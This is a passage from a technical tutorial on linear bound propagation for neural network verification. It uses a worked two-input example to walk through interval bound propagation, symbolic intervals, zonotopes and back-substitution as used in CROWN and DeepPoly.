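# Linear bound propagation for neural network verification, from interval arithmetic to α,β-CROWN

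## What is to be proven about a network, and the example used throughout

Linear bound propagation is a method for computing bounds on a neural network's output that hold for every input in a region. It encloses each nonlinear step of the network between straight lines, then combines these lines into one linear function of the input that never exceeds the network's output in the region. The minimum of this function is easy to compute and is a lower bound on the output. Researchers use such bounds to prove, for example, that no change of brightness below a certain size can alter the label a network gives to an image. The method is the core of α,β-CROWN, a verification program that won the field's annual competition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

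One can verify an ordinary program, such as a factorial routine, by comparing it with a definition of what it should compute. Nobody can write such a definition for "recognise a cat", as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, so for networks people prove narrower properties. The most studied is robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the answer. Albarghouthi also gives the example of a network that steers aircraft away from collisions and should turn right when an intruder approaches from the left. In control engineering, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, reduce the stability of a controlled system to the sign of a single expression over a range of states.

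### The network and its input region

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the preceding layer by fixed numbers, the weights, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, written z. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to z, here always the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. What comes out is the activation, h = ReLU(z). For a whole layer i, with the weights in a matrix W and the biases in a vector b, this reads

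z(i) = W(i) h(i−1) + b(i), h(i) = ReLU(z(i)),

where h(0) is the input x. The last layer has no ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases; a verifier takes them as they are.

The running example is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one layer of three hidden neurons:

- z1 = x1 + x2
- z2 = x1 − x2
- z3 = x1 + 1

The activations are h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2) and h3 = ReLU(z3). The neurons z1 and z2 come from a worked example in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019). At the input (0.5, −1), the pre-activations are −0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, and the activations are 0, 1.5 and 1.5.

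The input region is a box. Each input has its own interval, and the box contains every combination of values from these intervals. In the example, x1 and x2 both range over [−1, 1], so the box is a square.

### From a question about labels to f(x) > 0

The example throughout is a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The network has ten outputs, one per digit, and it labels an image with the digit whose output is largest. Suppose it labels an image as a 7. We want to prove that the label stays the same whenever each pixel changes by at most ε.

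The phrase "any pixel change up to ε" describes a box. A pixel with brightness p in the original can take any value in the interval from p − ε to p + ε, cut off at 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues picture the box as all images between a darkest one, with every pixel at the bottom of its interval, and a lightest one, with every pixel at the top.

The label stays 7 exactly when the output for 7 exceeds each of the nine other outputs throughout the box. The difference between the output for 7 and the output for, say, 3 is a margin. Since the outputs are linear in the last hidden activations, so is the margin: its weights are the row of the last matrix for 7 minus the row for 3, and its bias is the difference of the two biases. One can therefore fold the subtraction into the last layer and obtain a network with a single output f. The question becomes whether

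f(x) > 0 for every x in the box.

This is the specification. Robustness of the label 7 requires nine such specifications, one for each other label. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) stacks such margins in a matrix C and writes Cf(x) > 0. Equivalently, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) requires the smallest margin to be positive. An input in the box with f(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property.

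The competition's files instead describe a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists. For robustness, a counterexample is an input in the box to which the network gives a different label. Ladner and colleagues call a network, a specification and a time limit together an instance. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving the property or finding a counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

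A proof covers only the inputs inside the box. Rotating the 7 by a few degrees can change many pixels by more than ε, so a proof of robustness to brightness changes does not show that the network is robust to rotation.

### Why tests and attacks cannot prove it

Testing every input is infeasible. Singh and colleagues note that even if each of the 784 pixels could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images to test.

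An adversarial attack is a more directed search. The usual choice, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a point in the box, computes the direction in which the margin falls fastest, takes a small step that way, moves back into the box if the step has left it, and repeats. Restarting from many random points improves its chances of finding a counterexample. Any counterexample it finds disproves the property, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. But a counterexample may still exist when PGD finds none.

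Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much PGD can miss. They had an exact verifier, so for some networks they knew the answer for every test image. On an MNIST network with ε = 0.4, PGD showed that 39.22% of the test images were already misclassified or open to attack, but the true share was 48.98%. PGD therefore missed an existing counterexample for almost one image in ten, and the network would have wrongly seemed robust on those images. On a network of the same architecture with ε = 0.1, the gap was much smaller, with PGD showing 4.11% and the true share being 4.38%. PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest counterexample lay close to the edge of the box.

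More computing power narrows this gap but does not close it. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while behaving well around them. They attacked these networks with 1,000 restarts of PGD at 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, and kept 206 counterexamples that neither found. On the two models where they measured the distance from a planted counterexample to a correctly classified input, it averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073, in boxes that extend 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction, respectively. The experiment shows that such pockets of misclassified inputs can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them, because these networks are artificial. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states a general proposition: for any attack that samples a finite number of points, there are networks and false properties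 for which the attack reports "safe" with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

### Lower bounds, soundness and completeness

The quantity to estimate is the true minimum of f over the box. Running any input from the box through the network gives a value at or above this minimum, and an attack searches for the lowest such value. A verifier instead computes a lower bound on the minimum. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) accordingly treats attacks and verification as estimates of the same quantity from above and from below.

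A lower bound above zero proves the property, since f(x) is at least as large as the bound everywhere in the box. A verifier therefore often doesn't need the true minimum, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) notes is NP-complete to find in general. A negative lower bound leaves the property open. For example, −0.3 is a correct lower bound if the true minimum is 0.5, in which case the property holds and the bound is too loose to prove it, but also if the true minimum is −0.2, in which case the property is false.

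Two words describe what a verifier guarantees:

- It is **sound** if it never declares a false property proven.
- It is **complete** if it always reaches a definite answer, proven or refuted, given enough time.

A method that computes one lower bound and stops can be sound, but it is usually incomplete, because some true properties will get a negative bound. A complete method must do further work on those cases. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some of the questions. Soundness here assumes exact arithmetic. On a real computer, rounding errors and programming mistakes can still make an implementation of a sound method unsound.

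In practice, a loose lower bound can understate how robust a network is. Tjeng and colleagues compared several early incomplete methods with exact results on small MNIST networks, and the largest pixel change that any of these methods could certify was less than half of what the networks withstood.

### Pre-activation bounds, unstable neurons and relaxation

Without ReLUs, f would be a linear function of the input, and its minimum over a box could be computed in one line by setting each input to the lower end of its interval if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative. Only the ReLUs make the minimum hard to compute, and how much each one adds to the difficulty depends on the values it can receive.

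Pre-activation bounds, also called intermediate bounds, are numbers l and u with l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. They sort the neurons as follows:

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always passes its input on, so h = z. The neuron is stable, and more precisely stably active.
- If u ≤ 0, the ReLU always gives 0, so h = 0. The neuron is stable, and more precisely stably inactive.
- If l < 0 < u, the bounds do not settle the sign of z. The neuron is **unstable**.

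In the running example, z1 ranges from −2 at the corner (−1, −1) to 2 at (1, 1). z2 has the same range, with its extremes at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so both neurons are unstable. z3 lies between 0 and 2, so it is stable, and h3 = x1 + 1 throughout the box. These bounds are exact because each z is a linear function of inputs that vary independently. In deeper layers, the inputs to a neuron depend on each other, and quickly computed bounds are too wide. A neuron whose sign never changes may then still be classified as unstable, so whether a neuron is unstable depends on the bounds used.

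The number of unstable neurons is a better indicator of an instance's difficulty than the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. The network with an average of 121 unstable neurons per image took 3.5 seconds, while the one with 546 took 136 seconds. A third network was ten times as large, with 48,064 ReLUs, but had only 312 unstable neurons and took 46 seconds. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that once the sign of every unstable neuron is fixed, the network is linear up to a constant and the remaining problem is convex, but U unstable neurons allow up to 2^U combinations of signs.

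Relaxation avoids going through the combinations. It replaces a ReLU by linear inequalities that contain its graph between l and u. For z1, which lies between −2 and 2, one possible relaxation is

0 ≤ h1 ≤ 0.5 z1 + 1.

Every real pair of z1 and h1 satisfies it, but so do some impossible pairs, such as z1 = 0 with h1 = 1, where the true activation is 0. Minimising f over this larger set gives a value equal to or below the true minimum, so the result is a valid lower bound. The impossible pairs also make the bound loose, so a relaxation may fail to verify a verifiable network, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) warns.

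### The two properties and their true minima

Two different last layers on the same three neurons give the two properties of the running example:

- Property A: fA = 2.5 − h1 − h2 > 0
- Property B: fB = h1 + h2 − h3 + 1.5 > 0

We can read fA and fB as the margins of a classifier with the three outputs 0, h1 + h2 − 2.5 and h3 − h1 − h2 − 1.5. They are the amounts by which the first output exceeds the other two, so the properties together mean that the classifier gives the first label on the whole square.

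The two unstable neurons have four combinations of signs, few enough to check by hand. In each combination, both functions are linear in x1 and x2.

| Signs | Part of the square | fA | Lowest fA | fB | Lowest fB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ −x2 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5, where x1 = 1 | x1 + 0.5 | 0.5, at (0, 0) |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 < 0 | x1 < x2 and x1 ≥ −x2 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | tends to 0.5 near (1, 1) | x2 + 0.5 | tends to 0.5 near (0, 0) |
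| z1 < 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < −x2 | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | tends to 0.5 near (1, −1) | 0.5 − x2 | tends to 0.5 near (0, 0) |
| z1 < 0, z2 < 0 | x1 < x2 and x1 < −x2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 − x1 | tends to 0.5 near (0, 0) |

The true minimum is 0.5 for both functions, so both properties hold. If m is the larger of |x1| and |x2|, then |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| = 2m. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the sum h1 + h2 equals x1 + m, so fA = 2.5 − x1 − m and fB = 0.5 + m. Since x1 and m are at most 1, fA is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 along the entire edge x1 = 1. Since m is at least 0, fB is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only at the centre.

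Property B also shows how a test can mislead. All four corners of the square give fB = 1.5, three times the minimum. Lowering the constant in fB from 1.5 to 0.99 makes the function m − 0.01. The property then fails, but only in a square of side 0.02 around the centre, one ten-thousandth of the input area. The corners still give 0.99, and a thousand random inputs would miss that square about nine times in ten. PGD would find it easily, because this function slopes down to the centre from every side. But a large network's function can have many separate low points, and PGD may settle in one that isn't the lowest.

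Properties A and B test a bounding method in different ways because h1 and h2 have negative signs in fA and positive signs in fB. A lower bound on fA therefore requires upper bounds on the unstable activations, whereas a lower bound on fB requires lower bounds on them. For either property, a sound method can return a lower bound of at most 0.5, and any lower bound above 0 proves the property.

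## Interval arithmetic and why it loses precision (1966 to 2018)

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of single numbers. Ramon Moore, an American mathematician, set it out in his book *Interval Analysis* (1966), and scientists use it to keep track of rounding and measurement errors. A quantity that lies somewhere between a and b enters the calculation as the interval [a, b], and every operation returns an interval that contains all possible results:

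- The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d].
- A constant w times [a, b] is [wa, wb] if w ≥ 0, and [wb, wa] if w < 0.
- The product of [a, b] and [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four numbers ac, ad, bc and bd.
- An increasing function g turns [a, b] into [g(a), g(b)].

Subtraction follows from the first two rules, so [2, 3] − [0, 1] = [1, 3]. The rules for sums, multiplication by constants and increasing functions are enough for a feedforward ReLU network. Its weights are constants, so it never multiplies two uncertain numbers, and ReLU is an increasing function.

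### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies these rules to a network layer by layer, starting from the input box. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the new centres and radii are

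c′ = W c + b, r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with all its minus signs removed. The pre-activation bounds are l = c′ − r′ and u = c′ + r′, and the ReLU turns them into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

In the running example the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The three hidden neurons get the centres 0, 0 and 1 and the radii 2, 2 and 1, which gives the exact pre-activation bounds of the preceding section. After the ReLUs, all three activations have the interval [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1. The last layer then gives

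- fA = 2.5 − h1 − h2: centre 0.5, radius 2, so −1.5 ≤ fA ≤ 2.5
- fB = h1 + h2 − h3 + 1.5: centre 2.5, radius 3, so −0.5 ≤ fB ≤ 5.5

Since both true minima are 0.5, these lower bounds are correct but too loose to prove either property.

The proof that IBP is sound takes a few lines. Suppose that every activation h_k of the preceding layer lies within r_k of its centre c_k. For neuron j of the next layer,

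|z_j − c′_j| = |Σ_k W_jk (h_k − c_k)| ≤ Σ_k |W_jk| r_k = r′_j,

so z_j lies between its bounds. Since ReLU is increasing, l ≤ z ≤ u implies ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(u), and the activations lie in their intervals too. The input lies in the box by assumption, and the argument carries over from each layer to the next until it reaches the output.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) proves the same result from two other facts. Interval arithmetic returns the exact output for a box that is a single point, and enlarging a box never shrinks the resulting interval. The interval for a box must therefore contain the output at every point in the box. These facts also imply that cutting a box into pieces can't make the bounds worse.

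IBP needs about as little computation as a bounding method can. Each linear layer takes two matrix multiplications, one for the interval centres and one for the radii, whereas working directly with lower and upper ends would take four. Gowal and colleagues put the total computation at about two forward passes through the network.

### The dependency problem

IBP computes exact bounds for each neuron in the first layer, where the inputs vary independently. It loses precision when it combines neurons that depend on the same inputs, because an interval contains no information about which input produces which value. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this dependency problem with the function x − x on [0, 1]. Its value is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1].

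Both bounds in the running example have this problem. The bound fA ≥ −1.5 assumes that h1 and h2 are both 2 at the same time, but h1 is 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1). The bound fB ≥ −0.5 assumes that h1 = h2 = 0 and h3 = 2. For h1 and h2 to be 0, z1 and z2 must both be at most 0, and since z1 + z2 = 2x1, x1 can't be positive. But h3 is 2 only if x1 = 1.

The error can grow exponentially with depth. For example, applying a layer that replaces two numbers with their sum and difference twice doubles the original numbers, so an input radius of 1 should become 2. IBP doubles the radius at each layer, giving 4. After 20 such layers, its intervals are 2^10 = 1,024 times too wide. The ReLUs don't cause this error, since large enough biases would keep every ReLU in this network active.

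Folding the margin into the last layer, as the definition of f already does, avoids part of the loss by removing dependencies in that layer only. Suppose a classifier has the two outputs h + 1 and h, with h between 0 and 2. Bounding the outputs separately gives [1, 3] and [0, 2], so the lower bound on the margin is −1. In the folded layer, h cancels and the margin is exactly 1. Gowal and colleagues found that folding brought a small but consistent improvement when they used IBP for training.

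### Symbolic intervals and input bisection

Carrying linear functions forward instead of numbers keeps more of the dependencies. Wang and colleagues' verifier, ReluVal, stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron as linear functions of the input, and replaces them with numbers only where necessary.

Wang and colleagues explain the gain with a toy network for steering an aircraft. Its inputs are an intruder's distance x in [4, 6] and angle of approach y in [1, 5]. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the neurons by [11, 27] and [5, 11], so it bounds the output by [0, 22]. ReluVal subtracts the formulas first and gets x + 2y, whose exact range is [6, 16]. This proves that the steering angle stays below 20.

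The method works well here because both neurons are always positive. At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower function with 0, and it replaces the upper function with its maximum over the box unless that function is positive throughout. In the running example, this turns h1 and h2 into the interval [0, 2], and only h3 = x1 + 1 keeps its linear form. The lower bound on fB becomes the minimum of 0 + 0 − (x1 + 1) + 1.5 = 0.5 − x1, which is −0.5 as before. The bound on fA is also unchanged, at −1.5, so symbolic intervals alone don't improve on IBP for this network.

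ReluVal's second technique is to bisect the input box and bound each half separately. For x1 between −1 and 0, h1 and h2 are at most 1, and both lower bounds rise to 0.5. In the other half, nothing has improved yet. Cutting this half again at x2 = 0 makes z1 non-negative in the part with x2 ≥ 0, so ReluVal can keep h1 = x1 + x2. Now x1 cancels:

fB ≥ (x1 + x2) + 0 − (x1 + 1) + 1.5 = x2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5.

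The part with x2 ≤ 0 is its mirror image, with h2 in place of h1, so three boxes prove property B. Property A needs 11 boxes if one bisects x1 and x2 in turn and stops splitting a box once its bound is positive. The smallest boxes lie at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1).

Wang and colleagues prove that this process converges. Cutting every input's interval into N equal parts shrinks the overestimate at least in proportion to 1/N. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and halving the interval of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would give 2^784 boxes. ReluVal reduces the work by using the gradient and the width of each input's interval to estimate which input most influences the output, and bisecting that input's interval.

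The approach suits networks with few inputs. Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on ACAS Xu, a system of 45 small networks, each with five inputs, that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. On average, ReluVal was 200 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier verifier based on a specialised solver. Within 4 hours, it proved a property that Reluplex had not resolved after more than 5 days. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, ReluVal proved robustness for only 39.4% of 5,000 test images.

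### Zonotopes

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) took its approach from abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing ordinary programs. The analyst chooses a family of simple shapes, encloses the possible inputs in one of them, and defines how to compute a shape that encloses all possible results of each program step. This is IBP when the shapes are boxes, but AI2 could also use zonotopes, which keep the linear dependencies between neurons.

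A zonotope describes each neuron by a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols e1, e2, ..., each of which can take any value in [−1, 1]. Two neurons that depend on the same input share a symbol. In the running example x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. If a later layer adds z1 and z2, e2 cancels. Linear layers therefore lose no precision, however many there are, and the network of sums and differences above would get exact bounds.

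Only unstable ReLUs require an approximation. In AI2 this step was slow and imprecise, according to Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, because it relied on a costly operation that joins two zonotopes into one. Their own system, DeepZ, encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines. Among all such enclosures, the one with the smallest area has the slope λ = u/(u − l), and the new activation is

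h = λ z + μ + μ e_new, with μ = −u l / (2(u − l)).

The new symbol e_new stands for the unknown position between the two lines. For z1 and z2, l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5:

- h1 = 0.5 (e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5 e3
- h2 = 0.5 (e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5 e4
- h3 = 1 + e1

In the sum h1 + h2, the symbol e2 cancels and e1 + 1 + 0.5 e3 + 0.5 e4 remains. This gives

- fA = 1.5 − e1 − 0.5 e3 − 0.5 e4 ≥ −0.5
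- fB = 1.5 + 0.5 e3 + 0.5 e4 ≥ 0.5

DeepZ thus proves property B without bisection, and its bound equals the true minimum. For property A, its bound is 1 tighter than IBP's but still too loose to prove the property.

| Method, on the whole square | Range of fA | Range of fB |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| IBP | [−1.5, 2.5] | [−0.5, 5.5] |
| Symbolic intervals | [−1.5, 2.5] | [−0.5, 5.5] |
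| Zonotope (DeepZ) | [−0.5, 3.5] | [0.5, 2.5] |

The zonotope's upper bound on fA is worse than IBP's. The lower of the two parallel lines is below zero for negative z, so the zonotope allows h1 to fall to −1, which no ReLU can output. The region between the lines has area −lu (4 for z1), twice that of the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph, which is a triangle. The next section covers back-substitution, which allows the lower line to have a different slope from the upper line.

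Every unstable neuron also adds a noise symbol that all later layers have to carry, so the running time rises with the size of the input box. DeepZ could still handle networks far too large for input bisection. On an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons, it proved 97 of 100 robustness properties at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. On a network with 34,688 hidden neurons, the share it proved fell from 97% at ε = 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. Both networks had been specially trained to make robustness easier to prove.

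### Training networks to suit the bounds

One can also keep a loose bounding method and train the network so that the method gives tight bounds on it. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) proposed this in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, using several kinds of shapes to enclose the network's possible values. Their method, DiffAI, was used to train the networks in the DeepZ results just quoted.

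Gowal and colleagues showed that plain intervals are enough to train verifiably robust networks. For each training image, they use IBP to compute the worst outputs that the bounds allow, with the correct label's score at its lower bound and every other label's score at its upper bound. The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on these worst-case outputs. Since the bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, gradient descent can reduce both losses. Starting at the full ε would make the intervals far too wide and training unstable, so they begin with ε = 0 and the ordinary loss alone, then slowly raise both ε and the weight of the worst-case loss.

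IBP's speed matters even more in training than in verification, because training recomputes the bounds at every step. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP training, and 2 minutes with an earlier method that had tighter bounds.

The following results come from Gowal and colleagues. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose labels a verifier proves robust. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

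| Data and pixel change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, exact solver | Certified, IBP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% | 97.77% | 97.08% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34% | 91.95% | 91.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16% | 50.02% | 44.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49% | 32.04% | 31.56% |

In three of the four rows, IBP certifies almost as many images as an exact solver, so its bounds are nearly tight on these networks. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller change, the exact solver still certifies about six percentage points more. Training for robustness also reduced ordinary accuracy. A network of the same family with standard training labelled 83.34% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the one trained for a change of 8/255 labelled only about half correctly.

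These figures are from 2018. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) gave 60.5% as the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 95% standard accuracy. As the table shows, certified accuracy depends strongly on the permitted pixel change, so the 60.5% is not evidence of an improvement on the 32.04% at 8/255. As of 2026, certifiably trained networks also serve as a benchmark for comparing verifiers.

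### What interval arithmetic can and cannot prove

It is natural to ask whether the lost accuracy is a weakness of the training methods or of intervals themselves. The precision of IBP depends on how a network computes its function, and not only on the function. On the square, fB equals 0.5 plus the larger of |x1| and |x2|. Another network can compute the same function as

0.5 + |x1| + ReLU(|x2| − |x1|), with |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

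IBP gives at least 0 for each of the two terms after 0.5, so its lower bound is exactly 0.5 and proves the property.

Baader and colleagues proved that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which IBP, applied to any box in the region, returns the function's true range with an error of at most δ at either end. Their construction cuts the function's range into thin horizontal slices and builds one small network per slice. The interval IBP computes for each slice network always lies within [0, 1]. If the function lies clearly above the slice throughout a box, the interval is exactly [1, 1], and if it lies clearly below, the interval is exactly [0, 0]. Errors can therefore arise only in the slices next to the function's minimum and maximum over the box, at most four in all, and thinner slices make these errors smaller. The theorem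 does not show how large the network has to be for a realistic task, or whether training can find it.

Mirman and colleagues considered labelled points on a line and required IBP to prove each point's label on every interval around it, up to where the neighbouring point's region begins. They showed that no ReLU network can meet this requirement for a certain set of three points. A network with a single hidden layer can classify all these intervals correctly, so the limitation comes from IBP rather than from what networks can represent.

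For networks with one hidden layer, the limit is stricter. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. They show that with ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 or more points, IBP cannot prove the correct label within radius r of every point, where r is at most 1. At r = 0.5, nine points are enough to make the proof impossible, even though gaps of length 1 separate the intervals.

The two theorems are compatible. A continuous function has to pass through zero where the regions of two labels meet, so its margin falls below any fixed δ near the border, and the theorem of Baader and colleagues doesn't guarantee verification there. If there are gaps between the boxes, a continuous function can stay at 1 or −1 on each box and change sign in the gaps. A tolerance of 0.5 is then enough, and a network with more than one hidden layer can pass IBP verification on all the boxes.

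Mirman and colleagues take their results to explain why certified accuracy lags so far behind standard accuracy. This seems too strong for benchmarks with a fixed pixel change. As long as the boxes around images with different labels do not touch, there is a deep network that classifies all these images correctly and that IBP can certify on every one. That network may be enormous, gradient descent may be unable to find it, and it may do badly on new images. Neither theorem shows which of these causes the gap.

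## Linear bounds by back-substitution: Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly (2018 to 2019)

DeepZ encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Giving the lower line its own slope can make the enclosure tighter. Back-substitution then computes bounds by starting at the output and replacing each layer with its lines, until the bounds depend only on the input.

Four papers published within 14 months describe nearly the same procedure. Wong and Kolter (2017) derived it from linear programming in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built it directly from linear bounds on the ReLUs in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, and named it Fast-Lin. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), several of whom had worked on Fast-Lin, generalised it to CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness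 Certification with General Activation Functions*. Singh and colleagues derived DeepPoly, published in January 2019, from abstract interpretation.

### The triangle relaxation and its two-line version

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u. Between these bounds, the graph of h = ReLU(z) runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with these three corners:

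h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two inequalities hold because the larger of 0 and z is at least as large as either of them. The third bounds the ReLU from above by the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l). It holds because the ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the line segment joining two of its points. For z1 in the running example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 0.5 z1 + 1.

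This is the triangle relaxation, the tightest convex relaxation that considers the neuron alone. Wong and Kolter note that Rüdiger Ehlers had already used it in 2017, as one step in an exact verifier called Planet.

Back-substitution replaces h with a single linear function, so having two lower lines is a problem. Keeping both would mean following two expressions after one unstable neuron, four after two, and so on. Singh and colleagues therefore allow only one lower line per neuron. The two-line version of the relaxation is

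αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The lower line is valid for every such α, because αz ≤ z = h when z ≥ 0 and αz ≤ 0 = h when z < 0. The values α = 0 and α = 1 give the two lower sides of the triangle, and a value in between gives a line through the origin between them.

### The sign rule

Suppose that the output contains the term a·h, where a is a fixed coefficient, and we want a lower bound on it.

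- If a ≥ 0, a small h makes the term small. We use the lower line: a·h ≥ a·αz.
- If a < 0, a large h makes the term small. We use the upper line: a·h ≥ a·u(z − l)/(u − l).

Both inequalities hold for every z between l and u, so adding them up over all neurons gives a function that never exceeds the output. An upper bound uses the same two lines with their roles swapped.

Taking the wrong line makes the method unsound. Both activations in fA = 2.5 − h1 − h2 have negative coefficients. If we used the lower line h ≥ 0 for them, we would get a "lower bound" of 2.5, although fA is only 0.5 at the corner (1, 1). If the constant were 1 instead of 2.5, the function would be −1 at that corner and the property would be false, but the faulty method would return a lower bound of 1 and wrongly verify the property.

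### Back-substitution step by step

Suppose the network has L layers and the last layer computes f = W(L) h(L−1) + b(L). The algorithm keeps a row of coefficients A, initially W(L), and a constant d, initially b(L). It then repeats two steps for each hidden layer i, from the last to the first.

1. **Replace the ReLUs.** For each neuron j of layer i, take a slope s and an intercept t from the table below. Add A_j t_j to d for every neuron, then multiply each A_j by s_j. Now f ≥ A z(i) + d.
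2. **Replace the linear layer.** Since z(i) = W(i) h(i−1) + b(i), add A b(i) to d, then replace A with A W(i). Now f ≥ A h(i−1) + d.

| Neuron | Slope s | Intercept t |
|---|---|---|
| Stably active | 1 | 0 |
| Stably inactive | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, coefficient A_j ≥ 0 | α_j | 0 |
| Unstable, coefficient A_j < 0 | u_j/(u_j − l_j) | −u_j l_j/(u_j − l_j) |

After the first hidden layer, h(0) is the input itself, so f(x) ≥ A x + d for every x in the region.

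The soundness proof follows the steps of the algorithm. Step 1 uses the sign rule to replace each term with something equal or smaller, and step 2 is an exact substitution. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the result as a chain of lower bounds that begins with f and ends with a linear function of x, with each bound at most as large as the one before.

The gain over IBP comes from step 2. One input can influence the output along many paths, and multiplying A by W(i) adds their signed contributions, so contributions that cancel in the network also cancel in the product. On the network of sums and differences from the preceding section, whose ReLUs are all active, back-substitution is exact at any depth.

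Bounding several outputs at once requires one row of A per output. The sign rule applies to each entry of the matrix separately, because the same neuron can have a positive coefficient for one output and a negative one for another.

### Minimising over the input region

The last step is to find the minimum of A x + d. Suppose the region contains all x whose distance from a point x0 is at most ε in the p-norm, ‖x − x0‖_p ≤ ε. Then the minimum is

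A x0 + d − ε‖A‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, which means that ‖A‖_q is the largest value of A y when ‖y‖_p ≤ 1. For a box, p = ∞ and q = 1, and ‖A‖_1 is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For Euclidean distance, p = q = 2. When p = 1, the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, so A y is largest when the whole change is made to the input whose coefficient has the largest absolute value. The dual norm ‖A‖_∞ is therefore that absolute value.

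The formula needs no optimisation solver and gives the exact minimum of the linear function, so all the looseness in the final bound comes from the lines.

### The two properties of the running example

For property A, the algorithm starts with A = (−1, −1, 0) and d = 2.5. The coefficients of h1 and h2 are negative, so both neurons take the upper line, with slope 0.5 and intercept 1. Step 1 gives A = (−0.5, −0.5, 0) and d = 0.5. Step 2 replaces z1 with x1 + x2 and z2 with x1 − x2. The input x2 cancels, leaving

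fA ≥ 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5.

This bound improves on IBP's −1.5 by 1 and equals DeepZ's, but it still doesn't prove the property. It doesn't depend on the slope α. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that only unstable neurons with a non-negative coefficient have a free slope.

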